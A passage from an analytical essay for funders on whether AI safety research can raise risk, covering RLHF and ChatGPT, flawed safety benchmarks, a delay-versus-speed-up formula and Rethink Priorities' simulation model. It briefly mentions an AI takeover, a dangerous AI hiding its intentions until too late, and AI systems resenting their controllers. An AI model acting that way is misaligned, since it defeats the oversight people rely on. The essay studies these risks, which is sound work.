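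Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. They then found they had been using different totals. Habryka was thinking of $200–500 billion of AI investment a year, and Christiano was probably willing to agree that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have caused a delay of one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would be three to five times as harmful as average AI investment. He also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much more intense, an effect that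 an estimate in weeks would not include.

The evidence on how much RLHF contributed is messy. OpenAI released a model trained on highly rated examples and then a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the successor was modestly better, but other commenters noted that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively soon after its release in early 2023. If Microsoft trained it without RLHF, as another forum user guessed, then cheaper methods didn't yet yield a product a company could sell.

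One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could have done no good either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. That seems right, but it applies to the harm as well. If his team brought RLHF forward by a year, it gave safety researchers an extra year to work on the harder problems and companies an extra year to sell chatbots.

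For similar work today, a funder could ask product staff at AI companies whether the problem it addresses is holding back sales, and find out how close other teams are to the same method. The funder could also check a year later who has adopted it. Quick commercial adoption is ambiguous, since it shows both that the method works and that it has commercial value.

### People, money and attention

Safety work can help AI companies without improving any model. Warnings that AI will become enormously powerful attract investors and people who want to build it. Courses for safety researchers also train people whom companies can hire for non-safety work. Schmied writes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI have a similar worry about staffing.

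All three companies set out to build advanced AI, so their history is better evidence about the effects of introductions, endorsements and publicity than about the side effects of a research grant. The companies' defenders can argue, as Karnofsky did about OpenAI, that someone less careful would have taken the companies' place, though nobody can test this claim.

A funder can roughly test the effect of a training programme by comparing its graduates with similar applicants it turned down. Suppose that three years after a course, 15 of its 100 graduates are working to make AI more capable. If 25 of every 100 similar rejected applicants are doing the same, the course has probably drawn people away from that work. If only 5 are, the course has probably led more people into it.

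### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) is a forum essay whose title uses a slang term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies, which have higher safety standards, improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
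3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers propose than reckless companies will.

The author infers that when researchers show that more safeguards are necessary, only the cautious companies slow down. Reckless companies take the lead, and their lead grows because investors prefer the front-runner and better AI helps build better AI. If safety research were weaker, cautious companies would stay close enough to win sometimes. Strong policy alongside strong research would require every company to adopt the safeguards.

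All four premises could be true and safety research could still reduce risk, if the slowdown is small enough. In an invented example, a cautious company has a 60% chance of being in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and the risk of catastrophe is 4% if it leads and 10% if a reckless company does. The overall risk is 6.4%. New research then cuts the risk under the cautious company to 2% and changes nothing at the reckless one. Overall risk rises only if the resulting safeguards slow the cautious company enough to reduce its chance of leading to below 45%. If the reckless company adopts a little of the research, so that its risk falls to 9%, the threshold drops to about 37%.

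The author considers the second premise perhaps the weakest, but defends it by arguing that safety tests use up computing power, that failed tests force companies to retrain their models, and that cautious companies turn down lucrative contracts. The author's example is Anthropic, which the US government has designated a supply chain risk and whose products federal contractors can't use.

The essay also lists five ways its argument could be wrong. Even the worst companies may adopt some of the research. Investors may prefer safe companies, although the author sees little sign of it. Unsafe companies may suffer failures that set them back further than caution would have, unless a dangerous AI hides its intentions until it is too late. Safeguards may barely slow anyone down, especially if research makes testing cheaper. Finally, business customers may choose safer suppliers to avoid problems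 such as data leaks, but those aren't the problems that cause catastrophes.

Schmied left this route off his main list because it looks "somewhat falsified" to him now that Anthropic has taken the lead. One company's success is weak evidence, since Anthropic might be further ahead without its safeguards, but it does count against the prediction that caution soon leaves a company far behind.

The argument is strongest against research that finds new reasons for expensive tests, and weakest against research that makes existing safeguards cheap. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend work on cheap safeguards because developers are more likely to include a safety feature that costs them little. An applicant should be able to estimate how much computing time and delay a safeguard would add. After a year, the funder can check whether any of the less careful companies use it.

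The essay's remedy is to spend more on lobbying and policy. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), a similar piece, cites a tentative estimate from the research group Redwood Research that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. The estimate's author now expects a smaller reduction. Even the original figures compare two very different scenarios, and a funder would still have to judge how far another $100 million of lobbying would move the world from the first toward the second.

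### False reassurance

An imperfect safety test can increase risk if people rely on it too much. Suppose 10 of every 100 systems a company builds are dangerous. With no test, the company is wary and releases only 25 of the 100, without knowing which are dangerous, so on average it releases 2.5 dangerous ones. A funder then pays for a test that catches 60% of dangerous systems. The company trusts the test and releases every system that passes, including four dangerous ones.

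Some current safety tests produce scores that could lead people to trust a model too much. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they scored. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so an incompetent model can look well behaved. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a bias test as a safety result, even though the test's designers meant it only as a point of comparison and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Neither team studied whether such scores changed any company's decision to release a model.

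In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika thought false confidence was not yet the main problem, since many companies had no credible safety effort, but they told the field to watch for it. Critics also argued that RLHF hides problems. Christiano replied that he expected companies to patch visible faults whatever safety researchers did, using cruder methods if necessary.

Before paying for a test, a funder can ask the companies that would use it what result would make them delay a release. If they can't name one, the test will probably reassure people without protecting them.

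### Postponing failure until AI is more dangerous

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that even safety measures that work as intended may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her is a mistake. Their argument about AI has the same form:

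1. Certain failure: AI will at some point fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: one should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure with safety measures than without them.
4. Common decency: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

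It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They consider three kinds of reply.

Optimists deny the first premise because they think safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. If AI's power to protect and its power to harm grew together, the power to harm would eventually pull ahead by chance.

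Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, which casts doubt on the second premise. The authors think that mitigators face the same obstacles, and that measures to limit damage may themselves postpone failure. But they concede that a measure that makes failure both less likely and less severe, as handles fixed to the rock do for a climber's fall, could be a great idea.

Holists object to the focus on the first failure. They argue that a bigger failure might teach people more, that AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe, or that preventing smaller disasters might still be worthwhile if catastrophe is coming anyway. The paper responds that institutions learn slowly, that the benefits are speculative, and that AI that seems safe may attract more money and so hasten the catastrophe. It concedes that it has no conclusive argument against the hope that one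 terrible failure would end AI development for good.

The argument depends heavily on the first premise, as another invented example shows. Suppose the danger lasts ten years, after which people have either learned to make AI reliable or stopped building it. Each year, if AI has not yet failed, there is a 10% chance that it will. A failure in year one does 1 unit of damage, one in year two does 2, and so on. The chance of a failure within ten years is 65%, and the expected damage is 3.0 units.

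If a safety measure halves the yearly chance of failure to 5%, any failure that happens comes slightly later on average (year 5.1 instead of 4.6) and so does more damage, as Cappelen and colleagues fear. But the expected damage still falls, to 2.0 units, because the chance of any failure falls to 40%. If the danger never ended, a failure would be certain, and the same measure would double the expected damage from 10 units to 20. The argument therefore succeeds if safety work can only delay the first failure, but it can fail if the delay gives people enough time to remove the danger.

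The argument in *AI Safety* also concerns a different outcome from the one in projects A, B and C. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would not be an existential catastrophe, and it might frighten governments into preventing one. This supports the argument, since a safety measure that prevented such a disaster could raise existential risk. However, a commenter on the paper's LessWrong page objected that the main measure safety advocates want is a pause or a halt. A pause keeps AI from advancing, so the third premise doesn't apply to it.

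Although a funder can't observe a failure that safety work has postponed, it can observe whether companies respond to a new safeguard by giving AI systems more access and less supervision, and whether anyone still records and investigates the small failures that do occur.

### Policy, conflict and power

A law that reduces accidents can also change who holds power. Schmied notes that centralising control of AI raises the risk of authoritarian rule, while spreading it more widely raises the risk of misuse. Some measures might provoke a rival country, and if one political party takes up a campaign, the other may oppose it. Technical researchers can't entirely avoid these risks. Karnofsky, whom Schmied quotes, observes that alignment research also shapes policy, because policymakers notice how solvable alignment looks.

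Schmied supports these worries with arguments but gives no cases in which safety advocates caused such harm. Governments will make AI policy with or without safety funders, so the right comparator for a proposed law is whatever would otherwise pass. That might be a bill drafted by AI companies or an emergency measure after a disaster. A law that centralises some power could still be the safer choice.

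Much of the relevant information is public. The text of a bill shows who gains new powers, whether courts can review their decisions and when the powers expire. Polls taken before and after a campaign can show whether the gap between parties has widened, although other events will also affect the gap.

One commenter on Schmied's list added that people who fear AI doom might turn to violence, and that the focus on AI might draw attention from more pressing threats. A funder who compares AI safety work with the biosecurity work the same money could have bought has already counted part of the second harm. Listing it again as a harm of AI safety work would count that part twice.

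### Harm to AI systems

Researchers who try to keep AI under control may restrict, deceive, retrain or delete it. If AI systems have experiences that matter morally, these measures could harm them, possibly in enormous numbers. Schmied adds that if future AIs matter morally, preventing human extinction is worth less than people assume, presumably because AIs whose lives have value could outlast humanity. He also worries that controlling systems with humanlike characters could make them resent the people in charge.

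An AI system that turned on people out of resentment could cause a catastrophe, so that risk belongs in the project's basis points. Suffering among AI systems usually doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. It would count as a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition only if it were part of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A funder who cares about this suffering therefore has to record it separately, or it will count for zero in the analysis.

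No accepted test can show whether an AI system has experiences, so estimates of any harm that safety research does to these systems are close to guesswork. The sign of the net effect on them is also uncertain, because the same research might help people find out what AI systems are like and treat them better. A funder can still ask whether a project needs to deceive the systems it studies, how many copies it will run, and whether the team could store old versions instead of deleting them. If a gentler method would give the same safety result at a similar cost, the funder can require it without first deciding whether AI systems have experiences.

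## Weighing a speed-up against a safety gain

When a project makes AI safer but also speeds up its development, the safety gain is measured as a drop in the probability of catastrophe and the speed-up as lost time. A funder can't compare them without first deciding how much risk each lost day adds.

### One unit for both effects

Let g be the direct safety gain in basis points, a the number of days by which dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, and h the risk in basis points that each lost day adds. Then

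net risk reduction = g − h × a.

The funder also has to say what counts as a dangerous capability. One possible definition is AI that can do all of an AI company's research without human help.

Suppose that a one-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, or 100 basis points (bp). If that reduction is spread evenly over the year, h is about 0.27 bp a day. A project with a direct safety gain g of 4 bp that also brings dangerous AI forward by five days adds about 1.4 bp of risk through the speed-up, so it still reduces risk by about 2.6 bp overall. The project breaks even at a speed-up of g ÷ h, or about 15 days. At 30 days, it increases risk by about 4.2 bp overall.

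| Risk cut by a one-year delay | h per day | Speed-up that cancels a 4 bp gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.027 bp | 146 days |
| 1 percentage point | 0.27 bp | 15 days |
| 5 percentage points | 1.4 bp | 3 days |
| 10 percentage points | 2.7 bp | 1.5 days |

The formula also applies to the RLHF dispute. At 0.27 bp of risk per day of speed-up, the few days that Christiano attributed to his early work would have added about 1 bp, and the one to four weeks he attributed to ChatGPT's release about 2 to 8 bp.

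The figures for projects A, B and C already include the effect of any speed-up, so subtracting h × a from A's expected 1.1 bp would count it twice. At this value of h, a seven-day speed-up with no safety gain would produce A's bad outcome of 2 bp, and C's 1 bp corresponds to about four days.

### Estimating the speed-up

Finding a method early usually brings dangerous AI forward by much less than the head start. Suppose a team publishes a training method 180 days before anyone else would have found it, and developers who use it progress 5% faster. They gain 5% of 180 days, or nine days, and after that they would have had the method anyway. At 0.27 bp a day, the harm is about 2.5 bp. If nobody else would have found the method and dangerous capabilities were two years away, the speed-up would be about 35 days, and the harm would be more than twice as large as a 4 bp safety gain.

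The nine-day figure also depends on the leading developers adopting the method. If only companies far behind use it, the date when dangerous AI first appears may hardly change, though the race may become closer. Publishing the method makes wide adoption more likely, and at least one company, Anthropic, thinks that even a description of its research could help rivals. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy, so the redactions are weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

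How much a method speeds up progress depends on what limits that progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments, which the model treats as equally important. To double the overall pace of progress, researchers would need to work roughly four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times as fast once they have used up the easier ideas.

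The same assumptions, run in reverse, imply that a tool that makes every researcher 10% more productive speeds up overall progress by only about 3%. Over a 180-day head start, that amounts to about five days. A method that lets experiments need less computing power could matter more if computing power is scarce and researchers' time is a poor substitute for it. An evaluator should therefore ask applicants what would limit a company that already had their result.

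Safety research can also speed up deployment by changing when a company decides to launch. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an earlier timing model, Binder (2021) warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors will accept more risk than humanity should. Suppose a company launches as soon as the risk falls to a level it finds acceptable. If waiting cuts risk by 0.27 bp a day, a 4 bp safety gain lets the company launch about 15 days sooner at the same risk. The earlier launch cancels the safety gain, even though the research did not make the system more capable.

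### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where it reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. It measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI.

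The estimate depends on the method used. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

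Faster research can lower or raise a funder's estimate of a. Rivals will reach the same result sooner, so a 180-day head start may shrink to 90 days and the nine-day speed-up to four and a half. The safety benefit of being early shrinks too. But a method that improves AI now also improves the AI that does the next round of research, and the nine-day calculation leaves out that feedback.

Forecasters have found even the total acceleration hard to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Even with inside access, METR could narrow the figure only to about 1.3 to 3. A grantmaker's estimate for a single project will be even rougher, at best distinguishing hours from days and days from months.

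### How far a delay moves the date

Deliberate delays give a sense of what it takes to move the date by 15 days. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. At 0.27 bp a day, two to three days would remove 0.5 to 0.8 bp of risk.

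Amodei also committed Anthropic to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that if companies did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

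Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated delays to a later milestone, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They found that a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

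In these results, a one-off delay largely disappears, but a delay at every round of improvement adds up. The same probably applies to speed-ups. Even an important result from a safety team may bring the date forward by only a few days if rivals would soon have matched it. But a tool that speeds up every later round of AI research could easily cancel a 4 bp safety gain.

### Safety researchers' share of the field

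People often defend safety research by arguing that safety researchers do a small share of the world's capability work but a large share of its safety work, so their effect on safety matters more.

To test this, suppose that a year's delay cuts risk by 100 bp only because safety researchers get another year to work. Everyone's safety work over a year is then worth 100 bp, and a team that contributes 1% of it removes 1 bp. If the team also contributes 0.02% of the year's progress in capabilities, it brings dangerous AI forward by less than two hours and adds 0.02 bp. In general,

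net risk reduction = 100 bp × (share of safety progress − share of capability progress).

On these assumptions, the defence is correct whenever the team's share of safety progress is the larger of the two. The value of delay affects the size of the result but not its sign. The 15-day break-even point reflects the same relationship, since 4 bp is 4% of a year's safety progress and 15 days is 4% of a year.

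Both shares must be shares of progress, though, and headcounts can be a poor measure of progress. A few people who work out early what advanced AI will look like may give companies a plan to follow. If founding an AI company counts as capability work, the safety community's past share was probably substantial, given its part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This history is a weaker argument against a new grant today, because the companies already exist and many people outside the safety community now take advanced AI seriously.

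The defence also weakens if extra time has uses besides safety research. Governments could use it to pass laws, and companies could use it to improve security. If safety research accounts for only half the value of a year's delay, a team's share of safety progress must be more than twice its share of capability progress for the team to do good on balance.

Even if most safety research does good, a method that provides 0.5% of a year's safety progress and 1% of a year's capability progress adds 0.5 basis points of risk under the original assumption. If the safety problem is too hard for current approaches to solve, a team could do a large share of the work and barely reduce the risk, while any speed-up it caused would still add risk.

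### The case that delay helps

People disagree even about the sign of h. Those who think it is positive expect people to use extra time to make AI safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to work on alignment. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. In 2023 Christiano thought that holding RLHF back would have gained little time, but he now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

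Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* adds that more time lets people working on the risk build up resources and understand the problem better. It also accepts, as an important point, that an AI takeover is more likely if powerful AI arrives soon. That alone doesn't show how much delay would help, because a world where AI arrives early may be dangerous for other reasons.

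*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives a way to calculate h. In its basic model, the risk from launching superintelligence falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. A year's delay therefore reduces the risk by roughly its current level multiplied by that fraction. If the risk is 10% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year's delay cuts the risk to 9%, which gives the 0.27 bp a day used above. If the risk is 50%, the same rate of progress gives about 1.4 bp a day.

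Combining two estimates gives a larger value for h. Redwood Research's tentative figures imply that a strong international agreement would lower the risk of an AI takeover by 38 percentage points. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt 2025) describes a plan in which strong international cooperation gives safety researchers ten years. If the agreement provided that much time, and the time accounted for the whole reduction in risk, h would average about 1 bp a day, and a speed-up of about four days would cancel a 4 bp gain. This value of h is probably too high for delay alone, since the agreement would also bring more spending on safety and closer control of development.

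The value of a day also depends on when it falls. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Bostrom similarly expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, when researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. In some of his scenarios it is best to reach that stage sooner than planned and then pause for months or a few years.

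On this view, a project that shortens the early stage does much less harm than one that shortens the final pause, and it could even do good. But that depends on someone being willing and able to pause. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developer is now only a few months ahead, which doesn't leave much time for a company to pause on its own.

### The case that delay hurts

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it from civilian companies to the military. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, far longer than the US lead over China, so he favors an international agreement. If the attempt to reach one failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without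 losing.

The argument about rivals depends on who slows down, so it doesn't apply equally to every project. If A's team publishes a method that speeds up careful and reckless developers alike, their relative positions barely change, so fear of rivals is no reason to welcome the speed-up. If C's team shares such a method only with a careful company that is already ahead, that company gains a longer lead, which it could use for precautions. An evaluator who thinks this matters needs separate values of h for the two cases, and the one for C might be negative.

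Stockpiled computing power, often called a compute overhang, is another reason to doubt that delay helps. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could make a sudden jump when it ends, before people have adapted to weaker systems. On that view, faster progress now uses up some of the stockpile and makes later progress more gradual. A pause that also restrained hardware and research would avoid much of the problem. Lifland favours limits on how much computing power companies can use for AI research.

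Several other items on Bostrom's list, such as political extremism, a powerful enforcement apparatus and a temporary pause that becomes permanent, are risks of campaigning for a pause or enforcing one. A team that avoids a speed-up by keeping its results private doesn't create these risks. A funder should therefore count them against a proposal to campaign for a moratorium, but leave them out of h when evaluating A.

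To weigh forgone benefits, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

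Under his timing model, launching immediately can be better even when delay makes AI safer. Suppose a year's delay cuts the risk from 10% to 9%. If AI is launched now, the expected share of people who survive and benefit is 90%. In the model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so waiting a year lowers that share to 88.7%.

An annual death rate of one in 40 is too high for short delays. It fits an average of 40 years left to live, but most of those deaths lie decades ahead. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people die each year. With that rate, 90.3% would survive a year's wait and benefit, so waiting comes out slightly better than launching at once.

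Ordinary deaths don't count as existential catastrophes, so they don't change a figure in basis points. Bostrom also leaves future generations out of this paper, and notes that a planner who counts them could do best with very long delays. A funder who wants to include forgone benefits can ask how much extra risk would be worth accepting to avoid a year's delay. If the answer is 10 bp, the net value of the delay falls from 100 to 90 bp. If it is more than 100 bp, the funder should prefer the speed-up.

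Other existential risks do belong in h, because a delay prolongs people's exposure to any that safe AI would remove. Binder's rule, as Bostrom summarises it, is to wait until the proportional gain in safety no longer exceeds this background risk. In the same example, a year's delay raises the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of about 1.1%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless the other risks exceed about 1.1% a year.

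If h is negative, a speed-up reduces risk and the project has no break-even point. A funder who thinks there is an 80% chance that h is 0.27 bp a day and a 20% chance that it is −0.1 bp a day would use an average of about 0.2 bp. At that average, a speed-up of about 20 days cancels a 4 bp safety gain, compared with about 15 days if h is 0.27 bp.

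## Modelling an effect that may be good or bad

The calculation for projects A, B and C uses a formula that works for any project that could either lower or raise risk. It has four inputs:

- p, the chance that the project has any effect
- q, the chance that an effect is good
- b, the risk removed if the effect is good, in basis points (bp)
- r, the size of the harm if the effect is bad, as a multiple of b

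A good effect has probability p × q and removes b. A bad effect has probability p × (1 − q) and adds r × b. So

expected effect = p × b × [q − (1 − q) × r].

For A, p is 50%, b is 4 bp and q is 70%. The bad outcome of 2 bp is half the size of the good one, so r is 0.5. That gives 0.5 × 4 × [0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5], or 1.1 bp.

Only the part in square brackets can be negative. A funder who learns that A is twice as likely to have an effect should double the estimate, but has learned nothing about whether A does good or harm. Grant reviewers who ask only whether the team can do the work, and how much it would help, therefore can't find that a project is harmful.

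### The break-even point

The expected effect is zero when q = (1 − q) × r. Solving for q gives

break-even q = r ÷ (1 + r).

| Harm relative to benefit (r) | Break-even q | Harm if the benefit is 4 bp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 1.2 bp |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 bp |
| 1 | 50% | 4 bp |
| 2 | 67% | 8 bp |

A breaks even at one third, well below its assumed 70%. A funder who is more confident about the odds than about the size of the harm can instead solve the formula for r, which gives r = q ÷ (1 − q). At 70%, A does good on average as long as its bad outcome is less than 2.3 times the size of its good one, or about 9.3 bp. At Karnofsky's 51%, a harm only 4% larger than the benefit brings the average effect to zero.

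These figures compare A with no project. A needs a higher q against a stricter comparator, about 64% to match B's 0.925 bp. To match C's 1.3 bp, it needs about 77%, which is higher than its q.

*Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk by Clatterbuck (2024), a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, breaks a project's effect into similar parts. It concludes that projects which remove a great deal of risk per dollar can withstand a decent chance of backfire, but that backfire becomes extremely important at more realistic levels of risk reduction. That is true when a project has to beat some other use of the money. If A's good and bad outcomes were both ten times as large, A would need a q of only 36% to match B, instead of 64%. But its break-even point against no project would still be one third, because b doesn't affect the sign.

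### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a web tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, for comparing work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. Others had modelled such comparisons before, as its makers acknowledged. For work on existential risk, its standard inputs include the chance that a project backfires. (Rethink Priorities has since built a newer model, which underlies its Cross-Cause Fund.)

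Users give the tool a range of plausible values for each uncertain input. The tool then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values for these inputs and calculating a result each time. The 2023 version drew 150,000 sets of values. In each simulation, chance also determines whether the project has an effect and whether that effect is good. The tool then counts the years of human life that the project gained or lost.

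A comment on *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a forum post, lists the default inputs for a large project on AI misalignment. The project has a 97.3% chance of no effect, so p is 2.7%. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. As a share of the full benefit b, the expected effect is

0.027 × [0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3] = 0.027 × 0.61, or about 1.6%.

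If the harm were left out, the answer would be 1.9%, so the chance of backfire reduces the project's value by about an eighth. The low chance of any effect reduces it far more. With r at 0.3, the break-even q is 23%, far below the default of 70%.

Forum users questioned these numbers. One thought that a project costing $8 billion or more should have a better than 3% chance of success. A member of the Rethink Priorities team replied that money may not help if the technical problem is too hard, and may not be needed if it is easy. Even a good solution might fail for political reasons.

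Another user noticed that the large project was more likely to have no effect than a small one, whose default chance of having no effect is 96.4%. The makers agreed that this was odd. One of them suggested that a few billion dollars was "likely to shake things up", so the large project should perhaps have a higher chance of some effect (p) and a lower chance that the effect is good (q). Suppose p rises to 10% and q falls to 55%. The expected effect rises from 1.6% to about 4.2% of the full benefit, which a funder who looked only at expected value would see as an improvement, but the chance of doing harm also rises, from 0.8% to 4.5%.

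Although the model covers extinction and smaller catastrophes, it also omits outcomes short of extinction that might be just as bad, such as a permanent seizure of power by a small group.

### Why the estimated value changed sign

By default, the model covers the next 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. Users can extend this to a much longer future in which people settle other star systems. When Rethink Priorities did so, the average value of work on existential risk was positive in some runs of 150,000 simulations and negative in others, and it stabilized only after billions of simulations.

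Project A shows why. It would prevent a catastrophe in about 1.4 of every 10,000 simulations (0.5 × 0.7 × 4 bp) and cause one in about 0.3 of every 10,000. In a run of 150,000 simulations, that is about 21 futures saved and 4.5 lost. In the rest, A doesn't affect whether the catastrophe happens. If every future were worth the same, almost every run would show that A does more good than harm.

Now suppose that one future in ten is so large that the others hardly count. An average run would include about two of these large futures that A saves and 0.45 that it destroys. In about 7% of runs, the losses would outnumber the gains and make the run's average negative. If only one future in 10,000 were that large, nearly every run would contain none that A saved or destroyed, and so would miss most of A's value. A billion simulations would contain about 14 large futures that A saved and three that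 it destroyed, which is usually enough to get the sign right.

Futures in Rethink Priorities' model vary in size at least as much as this. Once people spread through space at a steady speed in every direction, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. The speed of expansion and the time until extinction therefore largely determine what a saved future is worth, and nobody knows either. Rethink Priorities found that results too rare and extreme to fit on its charts could account for much of the expected value. Changing the top of the range for one of these inputs can change the answer enormously, even though almost all the simulations look the same.

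### Simulation noise and real doubt about the sign

The swings are simulation noise and don't show that the sign of the project's effect is in doubt. Every run used the same inputs, which imply a single expected value, and the runs differed only in their random draws. Running a hundred times as many simulations will usually cut the noise to about a tenth.

An exact calculation avoids the noise, so the formula gives 1.1 bp for A every time. One forum user asked why Rethink Priorities needed random draws when the model mostly multiplies a few uncertain quantities. The model's developers answered that simulation lets them change the model freely, and that some parts would be hard to solve exactly, such as how long humanity lasts with and without the project. A contractor who had helped build the tool later wrote code for exact and numerical methods, and found the exact simplifications fairly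 easy but the numerical methods much harder.

Real doubt about the sign comes from the inputs, so we can look for it by varying them. If q for A could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the expected effect is between 0.5 and 1.7 bp, and A is worth doing at either end. If the bad outcome were 8 bp instead of 2, the same range of q would give an expected effect between −1 and +1.4 bp. At 70% it would be +0.2 bp, and a billion simulations would let us estimate that figure very precisely without making 70% any more likely to be right.

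A funder who has only a simulated result can rerun the simulation with the same inputs and new random draws. If the sign changes, the simulation used too few draws to determine it. Once the result is stable, the funder can vary q and r. If the sign changes then, the change reflects the funder's uncertainty about the project.

The chance that a project does harm is another separate quantity. A has a 15% chance of raising risk, and that figure stays at about 15% however many simulations the funder runs, because it describes how the project might turn out. The funder can still be completely confident that A's expected value is positive.

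### When backfire goes with a large future

The 2023 model draws each input independently, so it leaves out any correlation between them. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would colonise space fastest, the expected value of work on existential risk "might turn out to be massively negative".

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the future is small, worth 1 unit if humanity survives, and a 10% chance that it is large, worth 100 units. Project A's q is 75% if the future is small and 25% if it is large, so its average is still 70%. Everything else about A stays the same.

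| Future | Probability | Value if humanity survives | q | A's expected effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 1 | 75% | removes 1.25 bp |
| Large | 10% | 100 | 25% | adds 0.25 bp |

A still removes 1.1 bp on average (0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 0.25). If q were 70% in both futures, A's value would be 1.1 bp times the average value of the future, which is 10.9, or about +12. With the correlation it is

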